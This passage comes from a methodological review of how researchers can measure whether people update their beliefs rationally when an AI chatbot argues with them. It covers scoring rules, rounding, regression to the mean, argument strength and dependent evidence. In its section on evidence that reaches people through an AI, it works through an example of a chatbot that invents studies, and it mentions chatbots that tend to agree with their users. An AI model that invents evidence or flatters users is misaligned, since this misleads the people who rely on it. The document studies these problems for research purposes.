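Only the last term depends on her answer, and it is zero when *a* = *p*. Someone who is 80% sure the message is true and says so earns 96 points if it is true and 36 if it is false, for an expected score of 84. Answering 70% would lower her expected score to 83, and answering 100% would lower it to 80.

If the points are paid out as money, someone who dislikes risk may still answer closer to 50% than her true belief, because the two possible payments are more alike there. At 50% she gets 75 points whatever happens. Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* solves this in theory by turning the points into a chance of winning a fixed prize. She either wins the prize or doesn't, so her best strategy is to maximise her chance of winning, however she feels about risk.

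In practice, people often fail to follow this strategy. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told undergraduates the chance that a red urn had been selected, such as 3 in 10, and offered an $8 prize under the binarized rule for reporting that chance. Students only had to repeat the number, but 41.5% of answers were wrong when the screen showed the chances of winning for each possible answer, and the errors leaned towards 50%. One student explained that answering 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn had been selected. The share of wrong answers fell to 32.5% when students also had a calculator that worked out their overall chance of winning, and to 21.7% when the numbers were hidden and students were told only that honesty gave them the best chance. The bias can also change a study's conclusions. When Danz and colleagues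 repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women only in the version that hid the payment numbers.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, applied this lesson in a study of AI advice. Participants estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, a fact the researchers could check, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. The instructions said that honest answers gave the best chance of a bonus and gave the formula only at the end. In online studies, simply asking may be enough. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarized rule produced larger errors than simply asking and took participants more time and effort.

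Scoring rules also require the researcher to know the truth, because payments depend on it. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) proposes a method for questions where the truth can't be checked. Some participants report what they think others believe, the researcher infers the truth from the pattern of answers, and everyone else's payment depends on the inferred truth. This works only if the assumptions behind the inference hold. For a conspiracy theory, a researcher could base payments on the official account, but a participant who thinks that account is a lie would earn the most by reporting what she expects the researcher to count as true.

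Paying participants for their beliefs also assumes that they don't care which answer is true, which *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) calls perhaps the biggest pitfall of the method. A shopkeeper whose business would fail if the bus lanes succeeded might need the prize more in that case, so she could overstate the chance of success as insurance. People usually care about the topics in persuasion studies, so a clear question and a request for honesty are probably the best choice for most of these studies, although they don't stop people who exaggerate on purpose.

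### Answers near 0% and 100%

Rounding near the ends of the scale can hide the effect a study is trying to measure, because small differences there are large in log-odds. Moving from 95% to 99% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5, compared with about 1.2 for moving from 50% to 54%.

People routinely round their probability estimates, usually to multiples of 5 or 10, as *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) notes. *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022) examines answers to the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. About half of respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the opposite. Finer answers near the ends can still leave the odds less certain than coarser answers in the middle. If someone rounds to the nearest 5 and answers 95%, her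 belief could be anywhere from 92.5% to 97.5%, and the odds at the top of that range are 3.2 times the odds at the bottom. If she rounds to the nearest 10 and answers 50%, her belief could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, and the odds differ by a factor of only 1.5.

To deal with rounding, Giustinelli and colleagues use each person's other answers to infer how coarsely they round, then replace each reported number with an interval. Suppose the participant who answered 95% gets an interval of 92.5% to 97.5%, and says 98% after hearing about the holiday count. Taking the 98% at face value, her updating coefficient is 2.0 if she started at 92.5% and 0.3 if she started at 97.5%, so the researcher can't tell whether she over-updated or under-updated. The method also needs many answers from each person, which persuasion experiments rarely collect.

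Paying participants for accuracy barely helps when their beliefs are near 0% or 100%, because the quadratic and binarized rules penalise errors in percentage points. Danz and colleagues give the example of someone who is 99% sure but reports 89%. Her chance of winning the $8 prize falls by only one percentage point, which costs her 8 cents on average, but her reported odds are wrong by a factor of 12. A logarithmic rule, which bases the reward on the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true answer, penalises this error more. But its penalty is infinite for anyone who gave the true answer a probability of 0%, so researchers would have to cap it.

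Someone whose starting belief is exactly 0% or 100% should never change it, however good the AI's evidence, because odds of zero (for or against the claim) stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. Participants who start near the ends of the scale do change their beliefs, as they did in Kovach and colleagues' experiment when the AI contradicted them, so an answer of 100% probably means "very sure". Such answers are common. In that experiment, 14.1% of starting beliefs were between 96% and 100%. The problem affects final beliefs too. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that answers to fact-checking questions bunched more at the ends of the scale after people read the AI's response.

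A researcher could offer finer options near the ends, such as "1 in 1,000", but many people may not have beliefs that precise. The researcher could also analyse only participants who start between, say, 10% and 90%. This makes the calculation more reliable but excludes the most committed people, who are often the ones a study is about. In *Just the Facts*, the average starting confidence in the conspiracy theories was above 80%.

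### When the first answer decides which side the AI takes

Many experiments use the participant's first answer to choose what the AI will argue. Moore and colleagues' AI supported the statement if the participant rated it 50 or below, and opposed it otherwise. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), the AI tried to raise beliefs below 40 and lower beliefs above 60, and took a random side for those in between. These designs leave people room to move toward the AI's position, but they can also make random error look like persuasion.

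Suppose the true beliefs in a group average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and each answer adds random error with a standard deviation of 10. Real differences between people account for 80% of the variance in answers. Among the people who answer 80, more have overshot their true belief than undershot it, so their true beliefs average about 74 (50 plus 80% of the 30-point gap). If the researcher asked them again without any conversation, their answers would average about 74, an effect called regression to the mean. Because the AI's job was to argue these people down, the six-point fall would look like persuasion. In log-odds, that fall is about half the shift that the holiday count warrants.

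Comparison with a control group that talks with an AI about something else corrects for regression to the mean on average. In the second experiment of Costello and colleagues, 203 believers talked with an AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Their belief in their conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 points among believers whose AI argued against their theory. Regression to the mean and any effect of answering the same question twice therefore explain only a small part of the 14.6-point drop.

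Participants may change their beliefs because they spent several minutes thinking about the topic, or because they guessed what the researchers hope to find. Comparing them with people who had an unrelated chat doesn't remove these effects. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* suggests also having some people discuss the same question with an unbiased model. This should remove more of these effects, but it requires another group of participants and a decision about what counts as unbiased.

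A control group also can't correct errors in an individual's reported prior. Someone who answers 80% but really believes 74% will appear to over-react to the AI's counterargument even if she updates perfectly, and these designs make errors in that direction more common. Adjusting for the starting answer in a regression makes the comparison between randomly assigned groups more precise but doesn't remove this error. Regression to the mean alone could explain a finding that people who start furthest from the AI's position move the most.

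Researchers could randomly assign the AI's side for every participant, but then the AI would often argue for what the participant already believes. They could also ask for the starting belief twice, using one answer to choose the AI's side and the other to calculate the benchmark. Errors in the answer used for the benchmark would then not affect which side the AI took. People remember an answer they gave a minute ago, so the two questions probably need to be several days apart, and some participants won't come back.

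### Whether asking changes the belief

Asking people for a prior may change it. Someone who has typed 80% may feel committed to defending it, and someone who has to explain her reasons may realise how little she knows. Costello and colleagues partly tested the effect of explaining by having some participants rate their belief before they laid out their evidence, and belief fell by about as much as under the usual order. Those participants had still written a short explanation before rating, however, so the test doesn't show what people would have said without explaining anything. It could also reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half the effect the researchers were studying.

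For a more direct test, a researcher could skip the opening question for a random half of participants and compare the two halves' final ratings. Participants who weren't asked would have no individual benchmark, so the experiment would need many more people.

The concern is greater when researchers ask repeatedly. Moore and colleagues asked for the participant's belief after every message from the AI, which shows when the belief changed and how much it fluctuated. But participants had to take a public position several times during one short debate, and some may have stuck to their earlier number just to be consistent.

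### How firmly people hold a belief, and what else they believe

Suppose two people both give the bus lanes a 50% chance of working. One has read nothing about them, and the other has read ten conflicting reports. If both accept the holiday count's likelihood ratio of 2, both should move to 67%, even though it seems natural for the well-read person to move less.

Chan and colleagues explain why. Suppose someone thinks the right prior is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. The favourable count raises these figures to 33% and 89%. The count was also more likely if the 80% prior was right, so the weights on the two figures shift from equal to 40% and 60%. The weighted average is 67%, the same as if she had started from 50%.

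Firmness does matter when the belief concerns a rate, such as how often an AI is right, which is why Biswas and colleagues used hypothetical outcomes to infer it. Firmness also matters when it comes from having already seen the evidence. If the well-read person had already read about the holiday count, hearing about it again would give her no reason to change her belief, and its likelihood ratio for her would be 1. Researchers should therefore ask what participants already know. Costello and colleagues asked whether people had heard many arguments against their theory and whether they had discussed it with people who disagreed. The answers didn't detectably predict how much their beliefs changed. The AI's arguments may still have been new to them, or the two questions may have been too crude.

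It is difficult to measure how firmly a participant holds a starting belief. After participants stated a probability, Chan and colleagues had them choose between a bet that their estimate was within three percentage points of the truth and a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance at which someone switches to the lottery shows how sure she is of her estimate. This method works only when the experimenter knows the true probability, which rules out most topics in persuasion studies. Asking people for a whole distribution of beliefs avoids that problem, but Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller, who compared five ways of doing so in online surveys, describe it as difficult. Simple survey questions may measure something other than firmness. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), a study of search results and AI-generated podcasts, includes a question about whether a person's attitude is connected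 to their core moral values. Answering yes might predict resistance to evidence, but under Bayes' rule a connection to moral values isn't a reason to change a belief less.

Related beliefs matter because they affect the likelihoods. Someone who thinks the council fakes its traffic counts would expect a favourable count whether or not the lanes work, so her likelihood ratio is 1. If she and another participant both start at 50%, a favourable count could move the other person to 67%, while she could stay at 50% and still be a perfect Bayesian. Moore and colleagues drew up networks of related beliefs for 27 debate statements, averaging about 3.5 beliefs each. For example, believing that short-form video reduces attention spans supports the claim that social media make people stupid. For one statement, they had 76 participants rate every related belief before and after the conversation. Asking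 about related beliefs lengthens the survey, and each extra question may suggest an argument that the participant hadn't thought of.

An AI can also raise a possibility that the participant had never considered, such as a nearby factory closing between the two traffic counts. Wu (2026) points out in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that Bayes' theorem relates probabilities over alternatives that somebody has already specified. The participant had no prior for the factory closing, so the theorem can't be used to work out how much she should change her belief. A researcher could ask beforehand for the probability of "some other explanation", but the answers would be mostly guesswork.

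## How strong is an argument made in ordinary language?

The bus-lane examples so far have come with likelihood ratios, but a chatbot produces sentences, such as "journeys are a fifth shorter, and even the shopkeepers who opposed the lanes now like them". Someone has to estimate how much more likely a participant would be to read those sentences if the lanes work than if they don't. This is the benchmark's hardest input to estimate, and any error in it carries over to the warranted posterior.

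Researchers can avoid having to estimate an argument's strength by using artificial signals whose reliability they control. Otherwise they have to get the two likelihoods from the participant, from a panel of experts or lay judges, or from a language model. The choice changes what a gap between the reported and the warranted belief means. If the likelihoods are the participant's own, a gap shows that her beliefs are inconsistent. If they come from a panel or a model, a gap shows that she weighs the evidence differently from that source, which may itself be wrong.

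### Why similar arguments differ in strength

Logic is little help in grading everyday arguments, because it can only show whether a conclusion must follow, and in everyday arguments it almost never must. Textbooks therefore list common bad arguments as fallacies, but this doesn't work well either, because arguments of the same form can differ in strength. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a textbook fallacy called the argument from ignorance. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" also argues from missing evidence, but it can be a good argument.

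Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, explain the difference with Bayes' rule. Suppose safety tests detect a problem in 70% of toxic drugs and raise a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. A bad result then has a likelihood ratio of 7 in favour of toxicity, and raises a 50% belief that the drug is toxic to 88%. A clean result occurs for 90% of safe drugs and 30% of toxic ones, so it has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety, and raises a 50% belief that the drug is safe to 75%. "No side effects found" is therefore evidence of safety, though weaker than a bad result would be as evidence of toxicity. If nobody has tested the drug, finding no side effects is equally likely whether it is toxic or safe, so the ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 50%.

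Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, apply the same analysis to other fallacies. Slippery-slope arguments, which Adam Corner later studied with them, can be absurd (legalising gay marriage will lead to people marrying their pets) or fairly plausible (decriminalising cannabis will make hard drugs more acceptable). Their strength depends on their content, so a researcher can't measure how strong an AI's arguments are by counting fallacies.

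People's intuitions broadly follow this account. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on four topics. In one, Adam is "fairly convinced" that privatising public transport is beneficial, and Brenda tells him he can be certain because a research body said so in a newspaper interview. In another version, her source is a television interview with people in the street. Participants rated how convinced Adam should now be, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 5.58 when the source was reliable and 3.21 when it wasn't. Ratings were also higher for positive evidence than for negative evidence (4.53 against 4.27), and slightly higher when the starting belief was stronger (4.47 against 4.32).

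All three differences go the way Bayes' rule predicts. But Hahn and colleagues didn't ask anyone for likelihoods, so the experiment could test only the direction of the effects, not their size. *Rational argument, rational inference*, a review of this research, presents a Bayesian model that fits the ratings well, but the researchers chose the model's numbers to fit, so the result shows only that the ratings are compatible with some set of likelihoods. The review also describes a study in which Corner and Hahn used the Bayesian standard to compare how people judge scientific arguments, such as those about climate change, with how they judge arguments about everyday matters, such as whether concert tickets are still available.

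### Asking the participant

In a stronger test, participants supply the likelihoods themselves. Harris, Hsu and Madsen had participants read five dialogues in which someone argued against something because of its connection with Hitler. Four were about policies he had supposedly implemented, on subjects such as transport and smoking in parks, and the fifth was about a film he had supposedly liked. Participants first rated how convinced the listener should be, then estimated what proportion of bad policies and what proportion of good policies Hitler had been responsible for. Someone who answers 30% and 10% is treating the connection as evidence that the policy is bad, with a likelihood ratio of 3.

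The warranted posteriors computed from these answers accounted for 92% of the variation in the ratings across the five topics, and the researchers didn't adjust any number to improve the fit. This is good evidence that people's sense of an argument's strength is related to their likelihoods. It is weaker evidence about individuals, since the calculation compares five group averages, in which individual errors can cancel out.

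Shengelia and Lagnado (2021), in *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?*, made the comparison person by person, with less flattering results. They based their story on an English case in which a couple were accused of hurting their baby, who turned out to have a rare blood disorder. The 127 participants in the first experiment learned that the child was bleeding from the mouth and then, in stages, that he had bruises, that a hospital radiologist had reported fractures, that he had tested positive for the disorder, and that a second radiologist had seen no fractures. At each stage they estimated the chances of abuse and of the disorder. At the end they answered questions such as how likely children with and without the disorder are to test positive. The researchers used these answers to calculate what each participant should have believed at each stage.

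Beliefs mostly moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Participants changed their beliefs too little after learning of the bruises, which both abuse and the disorder could explain. They changed them too much after the positive blood test, when the average belief in the disorder rose from 16% to 95%. Shengelia and Lagnado think participants treated the two explanations as competitors, so evidence that supported both seemed not to favour either. In a second experiment, reminding participants before every question that both could be true didn't solve the problem.

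No AI was arguing with these participants, yet their stated beliefs still differed from the posteriors their own answers warranted, so a gap alone isn't a sign of bad influence. Shengelia and Lagnado also asked for the likelihoods last, and someone who had just put the probability of the disorder at 95% may have rated the blood test highly to be consistent.

The participants also ignored the starting figures. The story said that parents had abused 1 in 100 children admitted with this symptom, but the participants' average prior for abuse was 53%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise a prior of 1% to 17%, and a prior of 53% to 96%. Shengelia and Lagnado used each participant's own prior, so their benchmark did not count the 53% as an error.

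The main weakness of a benchmark built from the participant's own numbers is that any belief that follows from those numbers passes, however unreasonable the numbers are. Participants may also misunderstand the question. When asked how likely the traffic count would be if the lanes worked, they may instead estimate how likely the lanes are to work given the count, which is the posterior.

### Panels, experts and language models

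When the likelihoods come from other people, a participant can't use her own to excuse her credulity. In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (Karabelnicoff and Madsen, 2025), full-time professionals read emails in which one employee of an imaginary marketing agency advised another. Some emails cited data and others only the sender's opinion, and the sender was either reliable or unreliable. People wrote all the emails, but about half the participants saw them with the note "Edited by ChatGPT". Before and after reading each exchange, participants estimated the chance that the recipient would follow the advice.

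A separate panel of 70 people had rated the senders' trustworthiness and expertise and the strength of the arguments, each from 0 to 100. Karabelnicoff and Madsen put the panel's average ratings into a formula as the probabilities that the argument is strong and that the source is reliable. Each of the four combinations of strong or weak argument and reliable or unreliable source has its own pair of likelihoods, and the formula averages these using the ratings as weights.

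For example, suppose a strong argument from a reliable source has a likelihood of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Suppose the likelihoods are 0.6 and 0.4 when only the argument is strong or only the source is reliable, and 0.5 and 0.5 when neither is the case. If the panel rates the argument 75 and the source 80, the weighted averages of these likelihoods are 0.775 and 0.225, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.4. If the source's rating falls to 25, the ratio for the same argument falls to 1.8.

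The predictions explained about 86% of the variation in participants' final beliefs, with or without the ChatGPT note. Strong arguments and reliable senders each increased the change in belief by about 20 points, and the note reduced it by about 7. The 86% comes from a regression, which measures how closely the predicted and reported beliefs follow a straight line. It would be the same if every reported belief were seven points lower or half as far from 50%, so a model can fit very well while every participant over-updates or under-updates. To use such a model as a benchmark, researchers would also have to publish the slope and the average gap between predicted and reported beliefs.

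The question in this experiment is also a poor test of influence. Participants predicted what a colleague would do, and a manipulative email could make him more likely to follow the advice, so a participant who noticed the manipulation and raised her estimate would be reasoning well.

Using a panel has its own problems. A strength rating of 75 is not a likelihood, so researchers have to invent a way to convert it. It is probably better to ask panel members for frequencies directly. For example, in how many of 100 cities where bus lanes failed could somebody cite a study like this? Panel members also read the AI's words, so wording that makes weak evidence seem strong may fool them too. Experts are harder to fool, but they know things the participant doesn't. An expert who remembers that later research contradicted the careful study might give it a ratio of 1, while a participant who has never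 heard of that research would be right to change their belief a lot.

Judges also disagree about how strong an argument is, and averaging their ratings hides this. If one judge gives an argument a likelihood ratio of 2 and another gives it 8, the arithmetic mean is 5 and the geometric mean is 4. From a prior of 30%, the two judges' ratios warrant beliefs of 46% and 77%. Researchers should report this range, because it would be unfair to accuse a participant who falls within it of bad reasoning for missing the 63% that a ratio of 4 warrants.

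A language model could rate every argument in thousands of conversations, which no human panel could do at a reasonable cost. The benchmark would then measure agreement with that model's ratings. Those ratings may be unreliable, since the models tested in BASIL often contradicted their own likelihoods. A model similar to the persuading AI may also overrate its arguments because it accepts the same false claims and favors the same phrasing.

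Researchers can test for some of these faults. They can give the model evidence with a known likelihood ratio, such as the result of a medical test with published error rates, and check its answer. They can also check that the rating stays the same when they reword an argument without changing its content, and that it falls when they replace a real study with an invented one, provided the model can look up the study. Splitting a long message into single claims makes the rating easier, but the researchers then have to combine the separate ratings.

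### Arguments that rest on the same study

Under Bayes' rule, researchers can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true, and arguments in a conversation often aren't. Suppose a chatbot tells the participant that a study found shorter journeys, that a transport professor called the bus lanes a success, and that a newspaper described the city as a model for others. Each statement alone would have a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying them gives 27, which raises her probability from 30% to 92%.

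But if the professor and the newspaper were only repeating the study, they would have said the same things whether or not the lanes work. Once she knows the study's result, their statements have a ratio of 1, so the total is 3 and the warranted posterior is 56%. The general rule for two pieces of evidence is

$$\text{ratio of both} = \text{ratio of the first} \times \text{ratio of the second, given the first}$$

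and the same step repeats for each further piece.

If the participant reports 75%, her updating coefficient is 0.6 assuming the arguments are independent and 1.8 assuming they all rest on one study. Whether she seems to have updated too little or too much therefore depends entirely on which of these the researcher assumes. If the professor and the newspaper each did some checking of their own, each contributing a further likelihood ratio of 1.5, the warranted posterior is 74%, almost exactly what she reported.

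Dependence can also make arguments stronger. Suppose the chatbot reports shorter journeys without giving dates, and the participant gives the report a ratio of 2 because she suspects that the second count took place during the school holidays. The chatbot then adds that the count took place in term time. By itself, that fact is no evidence about whether the lanes work, so its ratio is 1. But it rules out the holidays as the explanation for the shorter journeys, so the two statements together might have a ratio of 8 or more. A judge who rated each statement separately and multiplied the ratios would get 2.

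People can combine several reports well when an experiment makes clear how independent and reliable the reports are. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes a study by Harris and Hahn in which police were looking for a body in a city, shown as a map of 100 squares. Two or three independent witnesses each marked the squares where the body might be. Participants first saw a case where the witnesses agreed completely, and how confident this made the police, so they could infer how reliable the witnesses were. They then judged the chance that the body was in a certain area when the witnesses' squares only partly overlapped. Bayes' rule predicted 91% of the variation in their answers, much better than a model in which people averaged the reports.

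Judging whether reports are independent seems harder. Kovach and colleagues discuss a study of professional radiologists who received an AI's prediction about an X-ray they had already examined. The radiologists gave the prediction too little weight, but they also ignored that the AI's opinion and their own were based partly on the same image. A participant in a persuasion study has even less information, because a chatbot may not mention that its three arguments share a source. If nothing suggests this to her, her own likelihoods justify a belief of 92%, even though a researcher who has traced the sources knows that 56% is the better answer.

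Researchers can avoid multiplying likelihood ratios by asking judges to rate the whole conversation as a single piece of evidence, but the judges then have to account for dependence between claims in their heads. Tracing each claim to its origin is slower but makes the assumption about dependence explicit. Publishing the warranted posterior under both full dependence and full independence would show readers how much the result depends on that assumption.

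### Evidence that reaches people through an AI

The participant sees only the chatbot's report of the traffic study, and the strength of that report depends on how the chatbot selects what to report. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) models the same problem with human experts, using a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked probabilities. In the model, the force of an expert's statement depends on both expertise and trustworthiness, because a speaker may lie or may not know the subject. In two experiments, participants' ratings of claims backed by experts broadly matched the model's predictions. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme* (2022) suggests using empirical studies of what makes experts reliable to decide which questions such a model should include.

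A chatbot that sometimes invents evidence shows how much this matters. Suppose a favourable study has an 80% chance of existing if the lanes work and a 20% chance if they don't, a likelihood ratio of 4. The AI always reports the study if it exists. If it doesn't exist, the AI invents it half of the time. If the lanes work, the participant will therefore hear about a study in 90% of cases: the 80% where it exists, plus half of the remaining 20%. If the lanes don't work, she will hear about one in 60% of cases: the 20% where it exists, plus half of the remaining 80%. The report's likelihood ratio is

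$$\frac{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.9}{0.6} = 1.5$$

From a prior of 30%, the study itself would warrant 63%, but the AI's report of it warrants only 39%.

How much invented studies weaken the evidence depends on the likelihoods themselves as well as their ratio. If the chances that a study exists are 8% and 2%, the ratio is still 4, but most of the studies that the AI reports are inventions. The ratio for the AI's report then falls to 1.06, which warrants a move only from 30% to 31%. If the AI invents a study 10% of the time instead of half, the ratio in the original example is 2.9. So besides a judge's ratio for the evidence, the researcher needs to know how common such evidence is and how often the AI makes it up.

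The calculation also depends on whose opinion of the AI it uses. If the participant thinks that chatbots never invent studies, moving to 63% is consistent with her beliefs. A researcher who knows the invention rate would conclude that she ended 24 points too high. Both judgments are correct, because she reasoned well from a wrong opinion of the AI. The same ambiguity arises when users misjudge a chatbot that tends to agree with them.

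In this example, the AI's silence is more informative than its speech. Silence shows that there is no study only if the AI would have reported any real one. In that case, the chance of silence is 20% if the lanes work and 80% if they don't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.25, and the participant's belief that the lanes work should drop from 30% to about 10%.

Hahn and colleagues illustrate the point with a colleague who hasn't said that he is not coming to the staff picnic. If nobody has replied yet, the organiser learns nothing from this, but if everyone has replied, he must be coming. Their second experiment, with 72 undergraduates, found that people respond to such differences. Participants found it more convincing to conclude that a book was in the library because the catalogue didn't list it as missing (6.2 out of 10) than to conclude that it was absent because the catalogue didn't list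 it as present (4.0). Most users don't know how thoroughly a chatbot has searched, so they can't tell how much to infer when it doesn't mention something.

### When participants know how accurate the AI is

An experimenter who controls the source can calculate the likelihood ratio exactly. The benchmark is then what someone who knew how the source worked should believe. Kovach and colleagues show that even this isn't straightforward. In their experiment, 377 Americans looked at photographs of the faces of 160 people, half of whom were over 21, and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. They gave estimates before and after seeing a verdict from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". This produced 60,252 usable pairs of beliefs.

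The AI judged whether people were over 21 and was right about 76% of the time. It gave an "over" verdict for 82.5% of people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, so that verdict has a likelihood ratio of 2.75. An "under" verdict has a ratio of 4 in favor of the person not being over 21. The researchers told half of the participants nothing about the AI. They told the other half its overall accuracy and, in every round, reminded them of its accuracy for each age group.

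Telling participants how accurate the AI was made almost no difference to how they changed their beliefs. On average, participants who knew the figures thought the AI was right 68% of the time, compared with 67% for those who didn't, so the first group may have learned little that it hadn't already guessed. Kovach and colleagues conclude that information about accuracy could still matter when people's opinion of an AI is badly wrong. Their AI gave only a verdict, and disclosing accuracy might work differently for a chatbot that gives reasons.

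In both groups, participants left their estimate alone in 78.6% of cases. When they changed it, the size of the change didn't follow Bayes' rule. Those who had put the chance at 10% or lower and then saw an "over" verdict went from an average of 2.5% to 32%, although a likelihood ratio of 2.75 would take someone from 2.5% to only 7%. Participants who started between 40% and 50% moved by only about 8 points, when someone at 45% should have gone to 69%. The verdict seems to have moved people far too much when they were sure it was wrong and too little when they were unsure.

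Careless first answers probably don't explain the large changes, because participants with an extreme belief that the AI confirmed moved by only 0.8 points on average when asked again. But being contradicted may have made people look at the photograph again, and anything they noticed would be new evidence that the ratio of 2.75 doesn't include.

Kovach and colleagues found that a simpler rule described the average data much better. Under this rule, someone who already leans towards the AI's verdict keeps their belief unchanged, and someone who leans the other way moves part of the way to 50%. The rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in beliefs, compared with 42% for a version of Grether's equation, though the Grether version was the best of the three models tested for 38% of participants. Many people may therefore take a phrase like "more likely over 21" to mean that they should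 put the probability above 50%, rather than as evidence of a particular strength. If so, an updating coefficient would describe them badly.

### Why almost any change fits some Bayesian model

The comparison with a ratio of 2.75 assumes that, for a person of a given age, the AI's verdict doesn't depend on anything the participant noticed in the photograph. Kovach and colleagues call this assumption signal-dependence neglect. Suppose a participant sees a teenager with a full beard and guesses that he is 25. If beards mislead the AI too, it will say "over 21" for almost any bearded face, and she learns almost nothing from its verdict. The right likelihoods are those for faces like this one, which she wasn't given.

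The assumption that participants and the AI made mistakes independently appears to have been at least slightly wrong. Participants' first estimates were right 62% of the time and the AI was right 76% of the time, so independent mistakes would have led them to agree in about 56% of cases. They agreed in 62.5%, so they probably tended to make mistakes about the same faces. When the AI agreed with a participant, its verdict was therefore weaker evidence than its overall accuracy implies.

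Bayes' rule hardly restricts what people can believe when nobody knows the data-generating process, meaning the rule that decides which message appears in which situation. For any two beliefs strictly between 0% and 100%, dividing the final odds by the starting odds gives a likelihood ratio that makes the change correct. Moving from 45% to 53% takes a ratio of 1.4, and moving from 2.5% to 32% takes a ratio of 18. Even someone whose belief that a person is over an age cutoff drops from 60% to 50% after the AI says "over" can be following Bayes' rule. She only has to think that, among people who look like this one, the AI says "over" 1.5 times as often for those under the cutoff as for those above it. The researcher therefore can't show that any of these people made a mistake.

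The only test left is the rule that people who start at exactly 0% or 100% should never move. Kovach and colleagues' data conflict with this rule, but people who report 0% may only mean "very unlikely". For part of their analysis, the researchers treated reports of 0% as 0.5%. Moving from 0.5% to 30% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 85. It is hard to believe, but not impossible, that this AI gave evidence that strong.

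Researchers have to add assumptions to recover a meaningful test, and some are easier to defend than others. In the photograph experiment, assuming independence and using the published accuracy rates gives an exact benchmark. A much weaker assumption, that an "over" verdict is never evidence that someone is under 21, requires only that beliefs don't move away from the verdict. This condition held for 98.1% of the reports, but most reports didn't change at all. Among those that did, about one in eleven moved away from the verdict.

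A researcher studying a persuasive conversation might assume that everyone who reads the same argument should give it the same likelihood ratio, so everyone's log-odds should shift by the same amount, wherever they started. This is a strict test, but it is unfair to participants whose other beliefs give them a good reason to distrust the evidence. The researcher could instead set a ceiling, for example by arguing that nobody could reasonably give the holiday traffic count a ratio above 5. Anyone who moved further would count as over-updating, and the researcher would have to defend only the ceiling. A ceiling can't identify people who moved too little, since a participant who doubts the chatbot can always defend a ratio close to 1.

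## Can unwarranted updating be detected without knowing how strong the evidence was?

Almost any single change of belief is consistent with some likelihood ratio, so a researcher who doesn't know how strong the evidence was has little basis for calling one participant's single answer unwarranted. But Bayes' rule restricts how beliefs change on average, whatever the evidence turns out to be, and a researcher can check this across many answers without rating any arguments. BASIL also avoids rating arguments by swapping a stranger's opinion for the user's, but this requires matched versions of the same message. Economists have developed tests that use only the beliefs people report.

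### Why a Bayesian can't expect to be persuaded

Before the bus-lane participant hears the careful study's result, she gives the claim a 30% chance. If she accepts the study's likelihoods (80% and 4%), she expects a favourable result with probability 26.8%, which would raise her belief to 90%, and an unfavourable one with probability 73.2%, which would lower it to 8%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two beliefs average exactly 30%. The holiday count would move her belief to 46% or 12.5%, and the weighted average is again 30%.

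The average has to come out this way. If she expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she would already have a reason to hold a higher belief now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale:

$$E[\pi_{t+1} \mid \text{everything she knows at time } t] = \pi_t$$

Here π is her belief and *E* means the average over everything that could happen next. A Bayesian can sometimes predict the direction of her next change of mind, although people often summarise the property by saying she can't. Before the careful study, the participant can be 73% sure that her belief will fall. But the fall would be 22 points and the rise would be 60, so the expected change is zero.

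### Belief movement and uncertainty reduction

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the martingale property into a test with two measures. Movement is the square of each change in belief, added up over all the changes. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a belief of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a change from π to π′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

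$$(\pi'-\pi)^2 - \left[\pi(1-\pi) - \pi'(1-\pi')\right] = (2\pi-1)(\pi-\pi')$$

Multiplying out both sides confirms the equation. The first factor on the right, 2π − 1, depends only on the belief she already holds, and the second averages zero for a Bayesian, so their product also averages zero. Expected movement therefore equals expected uncertainty reduction over any number of belief changes, and the equation contains no likelihoods. For the careful study, both equal 0.130.

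The test is based on the idea that, on average, someone who keeps changing her mind should become more certain, and someone who becomes very certain should have changed her beliefs a lot.

The right-hand side also shows that the test can detect only a tendency to drift towards 50% or away from it. The test can't detect anything in people who start at exactly 50%, because 2π − 1 is then zero. If everyone in a study went from 50% to 75%, they would clearly violate the martingale property, but the test would not detect it.

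The test also doesn't identify the error behind a violation. In a simple setting with one signal, Augenblick and Rabin show that movement is too high when people either underweight their prior or overweight the evidence, and too low when they make the opposite errors. Grether's regression separates these errors, but it requires the likelihood ratio.

### One path and many paths

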